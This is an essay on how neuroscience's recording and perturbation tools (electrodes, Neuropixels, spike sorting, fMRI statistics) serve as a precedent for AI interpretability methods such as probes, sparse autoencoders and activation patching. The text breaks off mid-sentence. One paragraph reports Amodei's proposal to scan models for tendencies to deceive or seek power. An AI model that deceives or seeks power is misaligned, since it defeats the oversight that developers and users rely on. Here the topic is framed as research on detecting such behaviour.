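# Neuroscience's recording and perturbation tools as a precedent for interpretability

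## What is compared, and what counts as accumulation

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its output. Researchers build tools to read the numbers inside a network, and tools to change those numbers and observe the effect. Neuroscientists have done the same kind of work on brains for about a century, using electrodes, scanners, dyes, light and surgery, and people in both fields now treat that work as a precedent. A new tool can let a field check old results and ask questions that were previously out of reach. It can also attract many researchers for a few years and leave behind findings that nobody ever sorts out. Distinguishing these outcomes requires some vocabulary from both fields and then a definition of accumulation.

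### Brains and artificial networks

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. It receives input from other neurons, and when the voltage across its membrane rises past a threshold, it fires a spike (also called an action potential), a pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels down a long fibre. At the end of the fibre, the pulse reaches synapses, junctions where the cell typically releases chemicals that raise or lower the next cell's voltage. Synapses vary in strength and change with experience, which is why most neuroscientists look for memory there.

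Artificial networks borrow the vocabulary and simplify nearly everything else. A unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, *a*, is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, which then stay fixed in ordinary use, while the activations change with every input. So a weight corresponds very roughly to the strength of a synapse, and an activation to how fast a neuron is firing. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next.

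A large language model is a network of this kind with many layers. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how it splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and revises that list at each layer using the preceding text. The numbers for "bat" may at first encode information about both the animal and the sport, then lose the information about the animal if "baseball" came earlier. The last step converts the numbers into a probability for every possible next token.

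Recording means reading activity without intending to change it. This is hard in a brain: electrical methods give fine timing and imaging gives fine spatial detail, but *Systems neuroscience* (Wiegert, Spehr and Hanganu-Opatz, 2023) notes that even the two together cannot yet follow brain activity in all its complexity. In an artificial network, anyone with access to the weights can read every activation exactly.

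Perturbation means changing activity or structure on purpose to see what depends on it. Researchers need it because two things can occur together in a recording without either depending on the other. *Trading places*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, gives a medical example. The drug L-DOPA eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and it also causes headaches. The headaches might therefore predict the relief, but a painkiller that removes the headache should leave the relief unchanged. Only an intervention can show that the relief doesn't depend on the headache.

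### The interpretability toolkit on one example

When asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a language model answers Austin, although the word "Texas" isn't in the question. The model may work out Texas as an intermediate step, or it may have stored a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Each of the main tools provides evidence about a different part of this process.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. For example, they could collect one layer's activations from thousands of prompts, some about Texan cities and some not, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If it also works on new prompts, that layer contains information about Texas. Keller and Eisenmann report a probe that read layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B and told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy on a test set.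 They call the method essentially equivalent to one that neuroscientists already used on brain scans. A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the information.

A *saliency map* scores each part of the input by how strongly the output depends on it, often by calculating how much the output would change if that part changed slightly. Here it would probably highlight "Dallas" and "capital", but it can't highlight Texas because Texas isn't in the input.

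The *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, answers a nuisance that early work on image networks ran into: single units often respond to several unrelated things. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations *h* of the first as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …

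Almost all the coefficients *c* are zero for any given input. Each dictionary item *d* is a direction in activation space, and researchers call it a *feature* when they take it to stand for one property, such as Texas.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components said to carry out a particular computation. For the Dallas question, researchers at Anthropic found that in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". So the model does seem to take the intermediate step. Keller and Eisenmann add that such tracing needs a lot of manual labelling and works only for some types of prompt.

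The perturbation tools test whether an explanation like this is right. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. If Texas is a real intermediate step, ablating the Texas feature should damage the answer. *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the network into another to measure its effect on the output. Researchers could run the question with San Francisco in place of Dallas, copy the activation that seems to represent the state into the Dallas run, and see whether the answer changes to Sacramento. (Ablating a component with its value from another input is the same operation, but "patching" is a better name when the aim is to study what the new value adds.) *Steering* turns a feature up or down and keeps it there while the model writes. In Anthropic's best-known demonstration, Golden Gate Claude,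 researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### Where the comparison comes from

Much of this programme goes back to *Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), then at OpenAI. They observed that most interpretability work looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. They proposed treating individual neurons, and even individual weights, as worthy of serious study, in the manner of neuroscience or cell biology, even if it took thousands of hours.

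Interpretability researchers borrowed methods from neuroscience as well as the metaphor. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves. Several use classic methods from the study of the visual system, such as finding the natural images that excite a unit most and then testing it on artificial curves at every angle. Others have no counterpart in a living brain. For one of these, the group worked out a curve-detecting procedure from the weights, then set the weights of a fresh copy by hand to follow it, and the copy largely behaved like the original.

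Olah and colleagues acknowledged that interpretability had no agreed objects of study, methods or way to evaluate results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues instead suggested the standard of natural science, under which anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. As encouragement, they cited the microscope, which by their account had little impact for around fifty years before Robert Hooke's drawings made it important.

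Five years later, in 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, compared interpretability to a different instrument. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that the aim had long been the analogue of "a highly precise and accurate MRI" for AI models. He had in mind something like a medical check-up, in which a model would be scanned for tendencies to deceive or seek power, treated for any problems found, and scanned again. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this goal within five to ten years. He also conceded that much was missing. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more.

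It takes decades of checking to get from an instrument like the early microscope, whose users don't yet know what they are looking at, to one like the hospital scanner, whose readings doctors act on. Striking pictures from interpretability don't settle whether the field is doing that checking. Neuroscience and machine learning also borrow methods from each other. The Transmitter describes neuroscientists taking up prediction contests and machine-learning researchers taking up ablation and the study of single units, but expresses doubt that the borrowed tools are strong enough for either field's work.

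### Do new tools drive neuroscience?

If tools drive progress in neuroscience, then a young field that builds tools quickly has reason for optimism. Many neuroscientists think they do, and *Grand Challenge at the Frontiers of Synaptic Neuroscience* describes a broad consensus that new technologies typically drive the major advances.

The philosopher John Bickle argues in *Revolutions in Neuroscience* (2016) that the field's real upheavals of the past 60 years depended on new experimental tools. He lists four such tools: recording from single cells in living animals, engineering mammals with altered genes, imaging the working human brain, and controlling chosen neurons with light. His account differs from the usual picture of scientific revolutions, which comes from Thomas Kuhn. In Kuhn's picture, results that don't fit the existing framework pile up until a new one replaces it.

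Bickle's account of gene deletion in mice shows how he thinks new tools come into use. By the late 1980s many researchers suspected that a lasting strengthening of synapses underlies learning. An experimenter named Morris had given rats a drug that blocks this strengthening, and they became worse at finding a platform hidden under cloudy water, though they could still swim to one with a visible marker. But the drug also disturbs synapses in other ways, as everyone in the field knew. Bickle calls this shared technical frustration a "motivating problem". Researchers addressed it with a method for deleting single genes in mice, which came from developmental biology. He calls the first papers that applied the method to memory "hook experiments", because they caught the profession's attention. A second phase of hook experiments then brings a tool to a wider public. In later work he put his claim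 more strongly, writing that in laboratory neurobiology new tool development "drives everything else".

Critics have disputed this on several grounds. Parker (2018), in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, holds that tools played only a minor part in the field's revolutions, because a revolution requires a change of concepts. He argues that someone who left the study of synaptic strengthening before 1990 would have no trouble following it after two decades of genetic methods, because many of the same issues remain, in the same language. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, offers a counterexample from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just behind the eyes. In one theory, the region represents the value of options, and in a rival theory, it represents the structure of the current task. Neither theory came from a new tool. The rival grew out of old lesion results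 that didn't fit, borrowed mathematics, experiments in rodents and modelling.

Parker and Bickle disagree partly because they use "revolution" differently. Parker keeps Kuhn's demanding sense of the word, while Bickle means a development that made a great deal of new work possible. A tool can meet Bickle's definition without overturning any concept.

The objection most relevant to interpretability comes from Colaço and Robins (2023), who separate the development of a tool from its uptake in *Why have “revolutionary” tools found purchase in memory science?* They look at chemical treatments that make brain tissue transparent, so that large populations of cells can be viewed under a microscope without slicing the tissue. The inventors had disease in mind, but Colaço and Robins think memory researchers adopted the treatments because they already believed that a memory lies in connections among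 many cells. Scientists who suspect that memories are stored in molecules inside the cell have much less use for transparent brains, and some of them propose to search the genome instead. Colaço and Robins admit that their argument rests partly on guesses about what researchers would have done if they had believed otherwise. Still, it seems right that engineering alone doesn't explain who adopts a tool.

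According to Amodei, the sparse autoencoder already existed in signal processing before interpretability researchers used it. It became attractive to them after their field had adopted the idea that the basic units of a network are features and that features are directions. *Zoom In* stated this idea as a deliberately speculative claim. If the idea is wrong or only partly right, the tool's popularity is no evidence in its favour, since the idea helped make the tool popular.

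### Four tests

Neither Bickle nor his critics give a way to tell whether a tool's results accumulate. The following tests are a working definition for comparing cases, not an established standard.

1. Quality rises on a fixed measure, meaning a test of the tool that stays the same from one version to the next.
2. Later tools build on earlier ones, or their makers calibrate them against earlier ones.
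3. Findings survive re-measurement, by other people or with other instruments.
4. People outside the inventing laboratory use the tool to answer new questions.

*Accumulation* is growth in which each new tool builds on earlier ones or is checked against them, so that the field can answer questions it could not answer before. *Churn* is turnover in which attention moves to a new method without anyone confirming or correcting the old method's findings.

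A fixed measure is most useful when there is *ground truth*, an independent record of what happened in the system. An electrode in the same cell can provide this for an optical sensor, and a network in which researchers planted a mechanism might provide it for an interpretability tool. Without ground truth, a tool's score can rise for years even if the tool isn't becoming more accurate.

A finding that fails re-measurement counts against the tool. But if the field notices the failure and corrects the record, it has learned something, so "churn" here refers only to cases where nobody re-measures.

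Use by outsiders is easy to confuse with popularity. Bickle identifies his second-phase hook experiments partly by their citations and public reach, both of which can be high when nobody has learned anything new. Parker borrows the term "Maslow's hammer" for the danger that people will use a tool because it is available rather than because it addresses a fundamental question.

An invented case shows how a tool can become popular while failing all four tests. Suppose a laboratory releases a program that colours each word of a prompt by its importance to the answer. It is free and fast and the pictures look good, so within a year they are common in conference talks. The developers choose new example prompts for each version, so nobody can tell whether version three is better than version two. Nobody deletes the brightly coloured word to see if the answer changes, and the makers of the next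 program start from scratch. When a student retrains the same network from a different random starting point, the colour moves from "Dallas" to "state", but the discrepancy is never published. Outside users add the pictures to papers to illustrate conclusions they had reached by other means. Then everyone switches to a better-looking program, and thousands of coloured prompts remain in the literature without anyone knowing which were right.

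## Electrodes, from single neurons to Neuropixels (1929 to 2026)

The electrode is the oldest recording tool that neuroscientists still use every day. Electrodes have improved almost steadily, with each new device removing a limit of the one before. Their history also shows that a field can work for decades before finding out how unreliable a basic step in its measurements is. The number of neurons recorded at once is among the weaker evidence of progress, though it is the figure people usually quote.

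### What one electrode picks up

When a neuron fires a spike, current flows through its membrane and the salty fluid around it, and the voltage in that fluid changes for about a millisecond. An extracellular electrode is a fine wire, insulated except at the tip, that stays outside the cells and measures this change. The signal is often under a tenth of a millivolt and shrinks quickly with distance. In a rat's cortex, an electrode can pick up spikes from cells up to about 140 micrometres away, a range that contains roughly 1,000 neurons. The spikes are large enough to tell one cell's from another's only within about 50 micrometres, where there are perhaps 100 neurons.

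The first simultaneous recording of more than one neuron was made in 1929 from a nerve in a frog's leg, according to a history cited in the Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, a running list of such experiments. But for decades most experimenters recorded one cell at a time, moving the electrode's tip until that cell's spikes stood out from the rest.

This was enough for one of the most famous results in neuroscience. In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from the visual cortex of cats while showing them spots of light, and the cells stayed silent. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, they had spent several hours on a single cell when they slid a black dot into the projector and the cell, which they were listening to over a loudspeaker, "went off like a machine gun". The edge of the glass slide, not the dot, had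 triggered it by casting a faint line across the retina, and the cell responded to lines at that angle.

Many cells in this part of the cortex respond most strongly to a bar or edge at a particular orientation within a small patch of the visual field, called the cell's receptive field. In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) proposed that a cell could get its orientation preference by adding up signals from cells whose round receptive fields lie in a row. In *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1968) found very similar types of cell in monkeys, with smaller receptive fields and greater sensitivity to orientation.

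A single electrode could show what a cell responds to, but it was a poor tool for studying how cells work together. Directly testing the idea about a row of inputs, for example, requires recording an input cell and its target at the same time. According to *The Development and Analysis of Integrated Neuroscience Data*, arrays let researchers ask how neurons interact, whereas single electrodes had limited them to questions about individual neurons.

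The sample of recorded neurons was also biased, because experimenters usually hand-picked neurons that responded strongly to whatever they were studying (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021, *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*). For example, an experimenter testing responses to a bar of light would skip a cell that never fired for it.

### From four wires to a chip

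If two cells are the same distance from a single electrode tip, their recorded spikes are about the same size and hard to separate. The tetrode, a bundle of four wires with tips about 50 micrometres apart, solves this by recording each cell from four positions. Each cell lies at a different set of distances from the tips, so its spike may be large on one wire and small on another.

Wires damage tissue, though, and *From Neurons to Cognition*, a review of recording technology, warns that inserting enough of them to record a large population can injure the brain severely. Engineers at the University of Michigan used lithography, the method for printing computer chips, to pack many recording sites onto thin silicon shanks. Probes of this type now typically have up to 64 sites per shank. The Utah array instead spread its sites sideways, using a ten-by-ten grid of silicon needles to sample a sheet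 of cortex, and became popular for recordings in monkeys and people. The next obstacle was wiring, because each added site needed a connection out of the head.

Neuropixels probes overcame this by putting the electronics on the probe itself. *Fully Integrated Silicon Probes for High-Density Recording of Neural Activity* (Jun, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2017) describes a shank 10 millimetres long and 70 micrometres wide, with 960 recording sites. Switches let the user choose 384 of the sites to record at once. Circuits at the base amplify the signals, digitise them and send them down a single thin cable. With two probes in one awake mouse, the team recorded 741 neurons from five brain structures, described as "putative" because software inferred them from the voltages. An earlier group had recorded more than 300 neurons with a 16-shank device, but its external electronics were too bulky for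 a freely moving animal.

*Neuropixels 2.0* (Steinmetz, Aydin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a probe with 5,120 sites on four shanks, about a third of the size of the previous version. Six laboratories implanted it in 21 rats and mice, and 20 of the implants worked. The main aim was to follow the same neurons for weeks, which is hard because the brain moves relative to the probe. If the sites are close together and lined up, a neuron that moves away from one site moves towards another, and software can correct for the shift.

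Steinmetz and colleagues tested the correction by moving the probe up and down in a known pattern. If the software failed, a neuron would seem to fire more whenever the probe came closer. Correction reduced the average absolute correlation between firing rate and probe position from 0.224 to 0.067, not far above the chance level of 0.042. To test tracking across days, they showed the animals a set of images and used each neuron's distinctive responses to check its identity. The software tracked over 90% of neurons for up to two weeks and over 80% for up to two months. Those figures come from the visual cortex, where responses to images can identify neurons, and may not hold elsewhere.

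*Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* describes a later version for monkeys that has 4,416 sites on a 45-millimetre shank but still records 384 channels at a time.

### Why it took a chip maker and a consortium

When the Neuropixels project began in 2013, the probes available to most researchers had 16 to 64 sensors. Timothy Harris, who led the project at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, wanted hundreds of sensors on each probe and enough probes to supply other laboratories at an affordable price. He told the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation that joined the project, that the design was not really at the cutting edge of chip making. But it was far beyond what a research laboratory could fabricate. Imec, a Belgian nanoelectronics centre, had the equipment and was willing to make small volumes.

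Funding was also a problem, because Harris expected a typical government agency to find the project risky. "We needed 5 million dollars—to make one thing," he said. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Allen Institute, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation and Wellcome funded the $5.5 million collaboration instead. Although that isn't much for an instrument that so many laboratories now use, it is a lot to risk on one device when most of the money is spent before anyone knows if the chip will work.

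Chip fabrication also made Neuropixels probes of the same model nearly identical, whereas the wire electrodes that laboratories twist themselves differ slightly from one laboratory to another. This uniformity makes it much easier to check a result in another laboratory, or to tell whether a new version of the probe is better than the old one.

### How fast the numbers grow

Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, surveyed five decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons recorded simultaneously had doubled about every seven years. They compared this trend to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that their fit covered 56 studies and gave a doubling time of 7.4 ± 0.4 years.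 Stevenson and Kording forecast recordings of about 1,000 neurons within roughly 15 years, and the retrospective notes that recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine.

More recent fits give shorter doubling times, ranging from about six years down to about 3.5. Newer data explain part of the difference, since growth sped up after 2011, but the choice of statistical model also matters. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the neuron counts gives a recording of two neurons from the 1960s as much weight as one of 700 neurons from 2017. A model that treats the numbers as counts gives more weight to the large recent recordings, and its doubling time is about 4.5 years. If the model also allows the pace of growth to change, the current doubling time is about 3.6 years, whereas the long estimate is an average over half a century.

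The choice makes a big difference to any forecast. A mouse's brain has roughly 70 million neurons. Starting from 1,000, researchers would need to increase the number 70,000-fold:

log₂(70,000,000 / 1,000) ≈ 16.1 doublings

16.1 × 7.4 years ≈ 119 years

16.1 × 3.5 years ≈ 56 years

Urai and colleagues give a wider range, from two decades to over a century, and call it speculative. They include optical imaging, which had already recorded a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. Only about six doublings remain from there, but imaging is too slow to give the exact timing of spikes. None of these forecasts accounts for how much hardware a brain can hold before the damage spoils the recording.

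### Turning voltages into neurons

The neuron counts from these probes all depend on *spike sorting*, in which software assigns each spike to a cell. *Opening the black box* (Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into five parts that nearly all modern programs share.

1. *Preprocessing.* The program filters the signal and subtracts noise common to all the sites. Some programs also correct for movement of the probe.
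2. *Peak detection.* It marks the sharp voltage changes that might be spikes.
3. *Feature extraction.* It reduces the shape of each possible spike, across several neighbouring sites, to a few numbers.
4. *Clustering.* It groups spikes with similar numbers, on the assumption that each group is one neuron, and averages each group into a template.
5. *Template matching.* It returns to the full recording and tries to rebuild it as a sum of templates, which can recover spikes that overlapped or that the second step missed.

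The last step amounts to an equation for the voltage *v* at time *t*:

v(t) ≈ T₁(t − t₁) + T₂(t − t₂) + T₃(t − t₃) + …

Each *T* is the template of some neuron, and each numbered *t* is a time when that neuron fired. The same template can appear many times. Afterwards, a person often reviews the results and splits, merges or rejects clusters. Spike timing helps with this, because a neuron cannot fire again for a short time after each spike. A cluster with many shorter gaps between spikes probably mixes several cells.

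Some of the difficulty comes from the cells. A neuron's spikes can shrink by as much as 80% during a rapid burst, so one cell may be mistaken for two. Two similar cells may also be mistaken for one.

Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting*, measured how much the choice of program matters by running six programs at their default settings on the same 15 minutes of Neuropixels data from a mouse. One program reported 187 neurons and another reported 628. All six agreed on only 33, less than a fifth of the shortest list, even though two programs were counted as finding the same neuron if only half the spikes matched. Two experts who cleaned up one program's output by hand agreed on only 226 of 351 neurons, or 64%.

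To find out which programs were right, Buccino and colleagues simulated a recording with 250 known neurons. The program Kilosort2 recovered 245 of them well, but it also reported 147 that didn't exist. Nearly all of each program's false neurons appeared in no other program's output. This suggests that much of the disagreement on real data comes from false neurons, and that a neuron two programs find independently is probably real. A neuron that only one program finds may still be real, because many real neurons also appeared in only one output when the team compared just two or three programs.

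Simulated recordings depend on the assumptions used to make them, so researchers also collect *paired recordings*. They place a second electrode inside a neuron, or right against it, while the probe records nearby, and test whether a sorting program recovers the same spike times from the probe alone. Paired recordings provide ground truth in the strict sense, but usually for only one cell at a time. *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* presents a public website that tests sorting programs on paired, simulated and hand-sorted recordings. No program was the most accurate across all probe types and conditions.

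The problem has persisted. Garcia and colleagues gave several clustering methods the exact time of every spike in a simulated recording of 500 neurons, more help than any method would get in practice. The best method still identified only 420 neurons. When they simulated probe movement and corrected for it with current software, every method did much worse. They conclude that movement is now the main bottleneck.

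That result seems to conflict with the near-chance correlation that Steinmetz and colleagues reported after their correction, but the two groups measured different things. Steinmetz and colleagues tested whether firing rates still correlated with the probe's movement, using a probe whose sites they had lined up to make correction easier. Garcia and colleagues counted correctly identified neurons on a simulated probe with the older layout. Software might remove most of the visible effect of movement and still blur the spikes enough to cause clustering errors.

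### What the extra neurons have taught

Urai and colleagues are optimistic about the field and credit large recordings with discoveries, but they argue that theories have not kept up with the data they should explain.

Some of the discoveries complicated the earlier account. In one experiment, researchers recorded about 30,000 neurons over many sessions in mice making visual judgements, and only about 18% of the cells in the primary visual cortex responded to the striped patterns they were shown. In an imaging study of about 60,000 neurons, many cells did not respond to visual stimuli. Hubel and Wiesel had found their orientation-selective cells in the same region. The new results don't refute theirs, because Hubel and Wiesel studied anaesthetised cats and monkeys rather than awake mice, but they do suggest that a sample can be misleading when experimenters pass over the cells that don't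 respond. Several groups also found that much of the activity across the mouse's cortex follows the animal's movements, including fidgets unrelated to the task.

Findings like these make favourite theories harder to test. In many decision experiments, for example, some neurons fire faster and faster until the animal chooses, as theorists had predicted for a brain that gradually adds up evidence. Urai and colleagues note that a combination of stimuli and small movements can produce the same ramp. Researchers had hoped that recording more of the right neurons would confirm their models, but they often found so many influences on each cell that they couldn't tell which computation they were looking at.

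In the review's clearest successes, a theory had already predicted a specific pattern. In the fly's brain, a small group of neurons tracks the direction the animal is heading, and they work as a ring, as theorists had long expected. Theory also predicted that the joint activity of grid cells, which help a rat keep track of its position, would trace out the surface of a doughnut. Recordings of many grid cells at once revealed that shape, which no single-cell recording could have done.

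There is also a mathematical reason to expect slower returns. Among *N* neurons there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a recording of 1,000 neurons contains nearly 500,000 possible interactions. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) raised this problem and expected the bottleneck to shift from obtaining data to interpreting it. His survey with Stevenson had examined how well models predict a neuron's spikes. According to the 2026 retrospective, models that treat each neuron separately gained nothing from larger recordings, while the accuracy of models with interactions grew roughly with the logarithm of *N*. If *N* grows exponentially over time, accuracy grows only linearly and must eventually level off.

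The complaint that insight has lagged behind is hard to prove, because nobody can measure insight the way they can count recorded neurons. The review establishes the narrower point that, in mammals, more data alone has rarely been enough to choose between theories.

### The electrode's record on the four tests

The number of neurons counted depends on the sorting program, so it is not a fixed measure of quality. In the comparison by Buccino and colleagues, the highest count was about 3.4 times the lowest, entirely because of the choice of software. At one doubling every 7.4 years, growth of that size would take about 13 years. The growth since the 1950s is much too large to be explained by differences in software, but small differences between papers may mean very little.

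Better measures include electrical noise, the share of neurons tracked over time and accuracy on paired recordings. The makers of Neuropixels reported such figures even when they were unflattering. For example, Steinmetz and colleagues reported that noise rose from 5.4 to 7.2 microvolts between the versions they compared, an increase they accepted in exchange for a smaller device.

The hardware builds on earlier hardware. Neuropixels software relies on the tetrode's principle that several sites should record each cell, and Jun and colleagues found that a typical neuron showed up on nine or ten sites. There is less continuity among the sorting programs. Garcia and colleagues list many older ones that are no longer maintained, including three of the six that Buccino and colleagues compared. But Garcia and colleagues also rebuilt several of their methods as interchangeable parts and tested the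 parts on the same simulated data, so the field can now learn which ideas worked.

Researchers found orientation-selective cells again in a second species, but the number of neurons they count in a single recording often changes when they use different software. The field has measured and published this inconsistency, so it doesn't count as churn.

Use by outsiders is the easiest test for Neuropixels to pass. Research centres were already testing more than 400 prototypes when the first Neuropixels paper appeared, and scientists have since used the probes in mice, rats, ferrets and monkeys. The probes have let them answer questions they could not answer with single electrodes, such as where signals about a choice appear across the brain, and the International Brain Laboratory has used them to map the whole mouse brain.

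Almost none of this work is needed to record from an artificial network. Neuroscientists took nearly a century to reach 700 neurons at once, about one in every 100,000 in a mouse's brain. A researcher can easily record all the activity in an artificial network, without noise, drift or damage, and can repeat the run exactly. Interpretability therefore started with the complete recordings that neuroscience has been working toward, although such recordings do not explain a network by themselves.

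Spike sorting is the part of this history that applies to interpretability. Template matching rebuilds a voltage as a sum of items from a learned catalogue, and a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a network's activations in much the same way. Both can split one real thing into two, merge two into one, or produce items that correspond to nothing. A neuron exists whatever the software reports, and a second electrode can show when it fired, but researchers have no such independent record for a feature in an ordinary language model. They can compare one autoencoder with another, which is like comparing two spike-sorting programs, or test an autoencoder on a network in which they planted the answer, which is like testing a sorter on a simulated recording.

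## The fMRI boom and its statistical reckoning (1990 to 2020)

Electrodes record the spikes of a few hundred cells and have to be inserted into the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which dates from the early 1990s, covers the whole brain of a healthy volunteer without surgery. But its signal, which comes from the blood, is slow and indirect, and each scan contains so many measurements that some will look meaningful by chance. From 2009 onwards, a series of papers showed how easily researchers could mistake chance results for discoveries. Interpretability researchers have since run the same kind of check on their own methods.

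### From blood oxygen to a coloured map

When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and deliver more oxygen than the cells use. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, slightly disturbs a magnetic field after giving up its oxygen. The extra blood flushes some of this deoxygenated haemoglobin away, so the scanner's signal rises. Researchers call this the BOLD signal, for "blood oxygenation level dependent". It takes several seconds to peak, which is far too slow to follow individual spikes.

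*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual analysis. The scanner divides the head into roughly cube-shaped volumes called voxels, each between 1 and 125 cubic millimetres. Even the smallest can hold tens of thousands of neurons. An image has 40,000 to 500,000 voxels, and the scanner takes a new one every two or three seconds, which gives a record of each voxel's signal over time. Software then smooths the images by averaging each voxel with its neighbours, and usually stretches the images of each person's brain to fit a standard one.

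Almost any task engages most of the brain, so researchers compare two tasks, such as reading words and looking at patterns without words. For every voxel, a program fits an equation like this:

signal(t) = β × expected(t) + baseline + noise(t)

Here *expected(t)* is the rise and fall in the signal that the task schedule should produce in a voxel that responds to reading, and β is how strongly the voxel being tested follows that pattern. The program divides its estimate of β by the estimate's uncertainty and converts the result into a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the voxel didn't respond to the difference between the tasks. Researchers then colour in the voxels whose *p*-values fall below a threshold. Each voxel gets its own test, so one picture can involve 100,000 tests.

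### What people read into the pictures

According to *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), early fMRI researchers mostly thought of the brain as a set of separate regions with well-defined functions. They wanted maps with a few sharply bounded areas, and a strict threshold produced them. The use of fMRI spread quickly to new topics. Vul and colleagues write that fMRI studies of emotion, personality and social behaviour scarcely existed in the late 1990s. By 2009 this research had several new journals, new government funding and papers in *Science* and *Nature*. But the MIT neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher told Science News, in *Trawling the brain*, that "many of the published findings are unlikely to replicate".

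Some of the problems lay in how researchers reasoned from the data. In 2006, the psychologist Russell Poldrack criticised *reverse inference*, which means inferring a person's mental state from activity in a brain region. For example, if an experiment shows that a region becomes more active when people are afraid, a researcher might conclude that anyone in whom the region is active must be afraid. As *What Should Be the Roles of Conscious States and Brain States* explains, researchers have linked the same region to several psychological functions, so its activity doesn't identify any one of them.

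Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region is active in 80% of frightening tasks and 40% of other tasks. If half of all the tasks are frightening, seeing the region active raises the probability of fear from 50% to 67%:

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

If only one task in ten is frightening, the probability that this one was is still just 18%. A cleaner scan wouldn't strengthen the inference, which is weak because the region also responds to many other things. An experiment on fear alone can't measure those other responses.

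### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to determine what emotion the person in each photograph was feeling. They then compared the photograph periods with the rest periods, using a threshold of *p* < 0.001. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the threshold, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

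That threshold sounds strict. It was the common standard in early fMRI studies, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, and is 50 times as demanding as the usual 0.05. But the expected number of false positives is the threshold multiplied by the number of tests:

8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8 for the salmon

130,000 × 0.001 = 130 for a typical fMRI volume

If the salmon's voxels were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or more than 99.9%. The salmon had twice the expected eight false positives, but this is less surprising than it would be if the voxels were independent. Smoothing correlates the noise in neighbouring voxels, so false positives come in clumps and their number varies a lot between scans.

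The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. It controls the *familywise error rate*, the probability of even one false positive. To keep that rate at 5% in the salmon, a voxel would need a *p*-value of about 0.000006 or less. Other corrections control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. Bennett and colleagues tried a method of each kind, and no voxels passed under either, even when they relaxed the permitted rate to 25%.

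Major fMRI programs already included such corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. In the journal version of their poster, Bennett and colleagues reported that between 60% and 75% of the papers published in five journals in 2008 had corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had. Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers skipped the corrections because they were reluctant to lose results. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a later count in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction.

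The salmon study showed that a standard correction removes the false activity, but people often cite it as proof that fMRI is unreliable. Taylor and colleagues blame the paper's only figure, which shows the salmon before correction, while the corrected result appears only in the text. Because the original data have been lost, Taylor and colleagues scanned a different dead salmon, using a flashing checkerboard as the stimulus. This scan also showed clusters of false activity before correction and none after.

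### Correlations chosen for being high

Correcting for the number of tests limits how many voxels pass by chance, but it doesn't reduce the apparent effect in those that do. Vul and colleagues became suspicious of studies that correlated people's brain activity with their personalities or emotions. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in one region and distress at social rejection. Another reported a correlation of 0.96 between a region's response to angry speech and proneness to anxiety.

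Such figures are hard to square with how noisy the measurements are. The *reliability* of a measure is how well it correlates with itself when the same people take it again, and it limits how well the measure can correlate with anything else:

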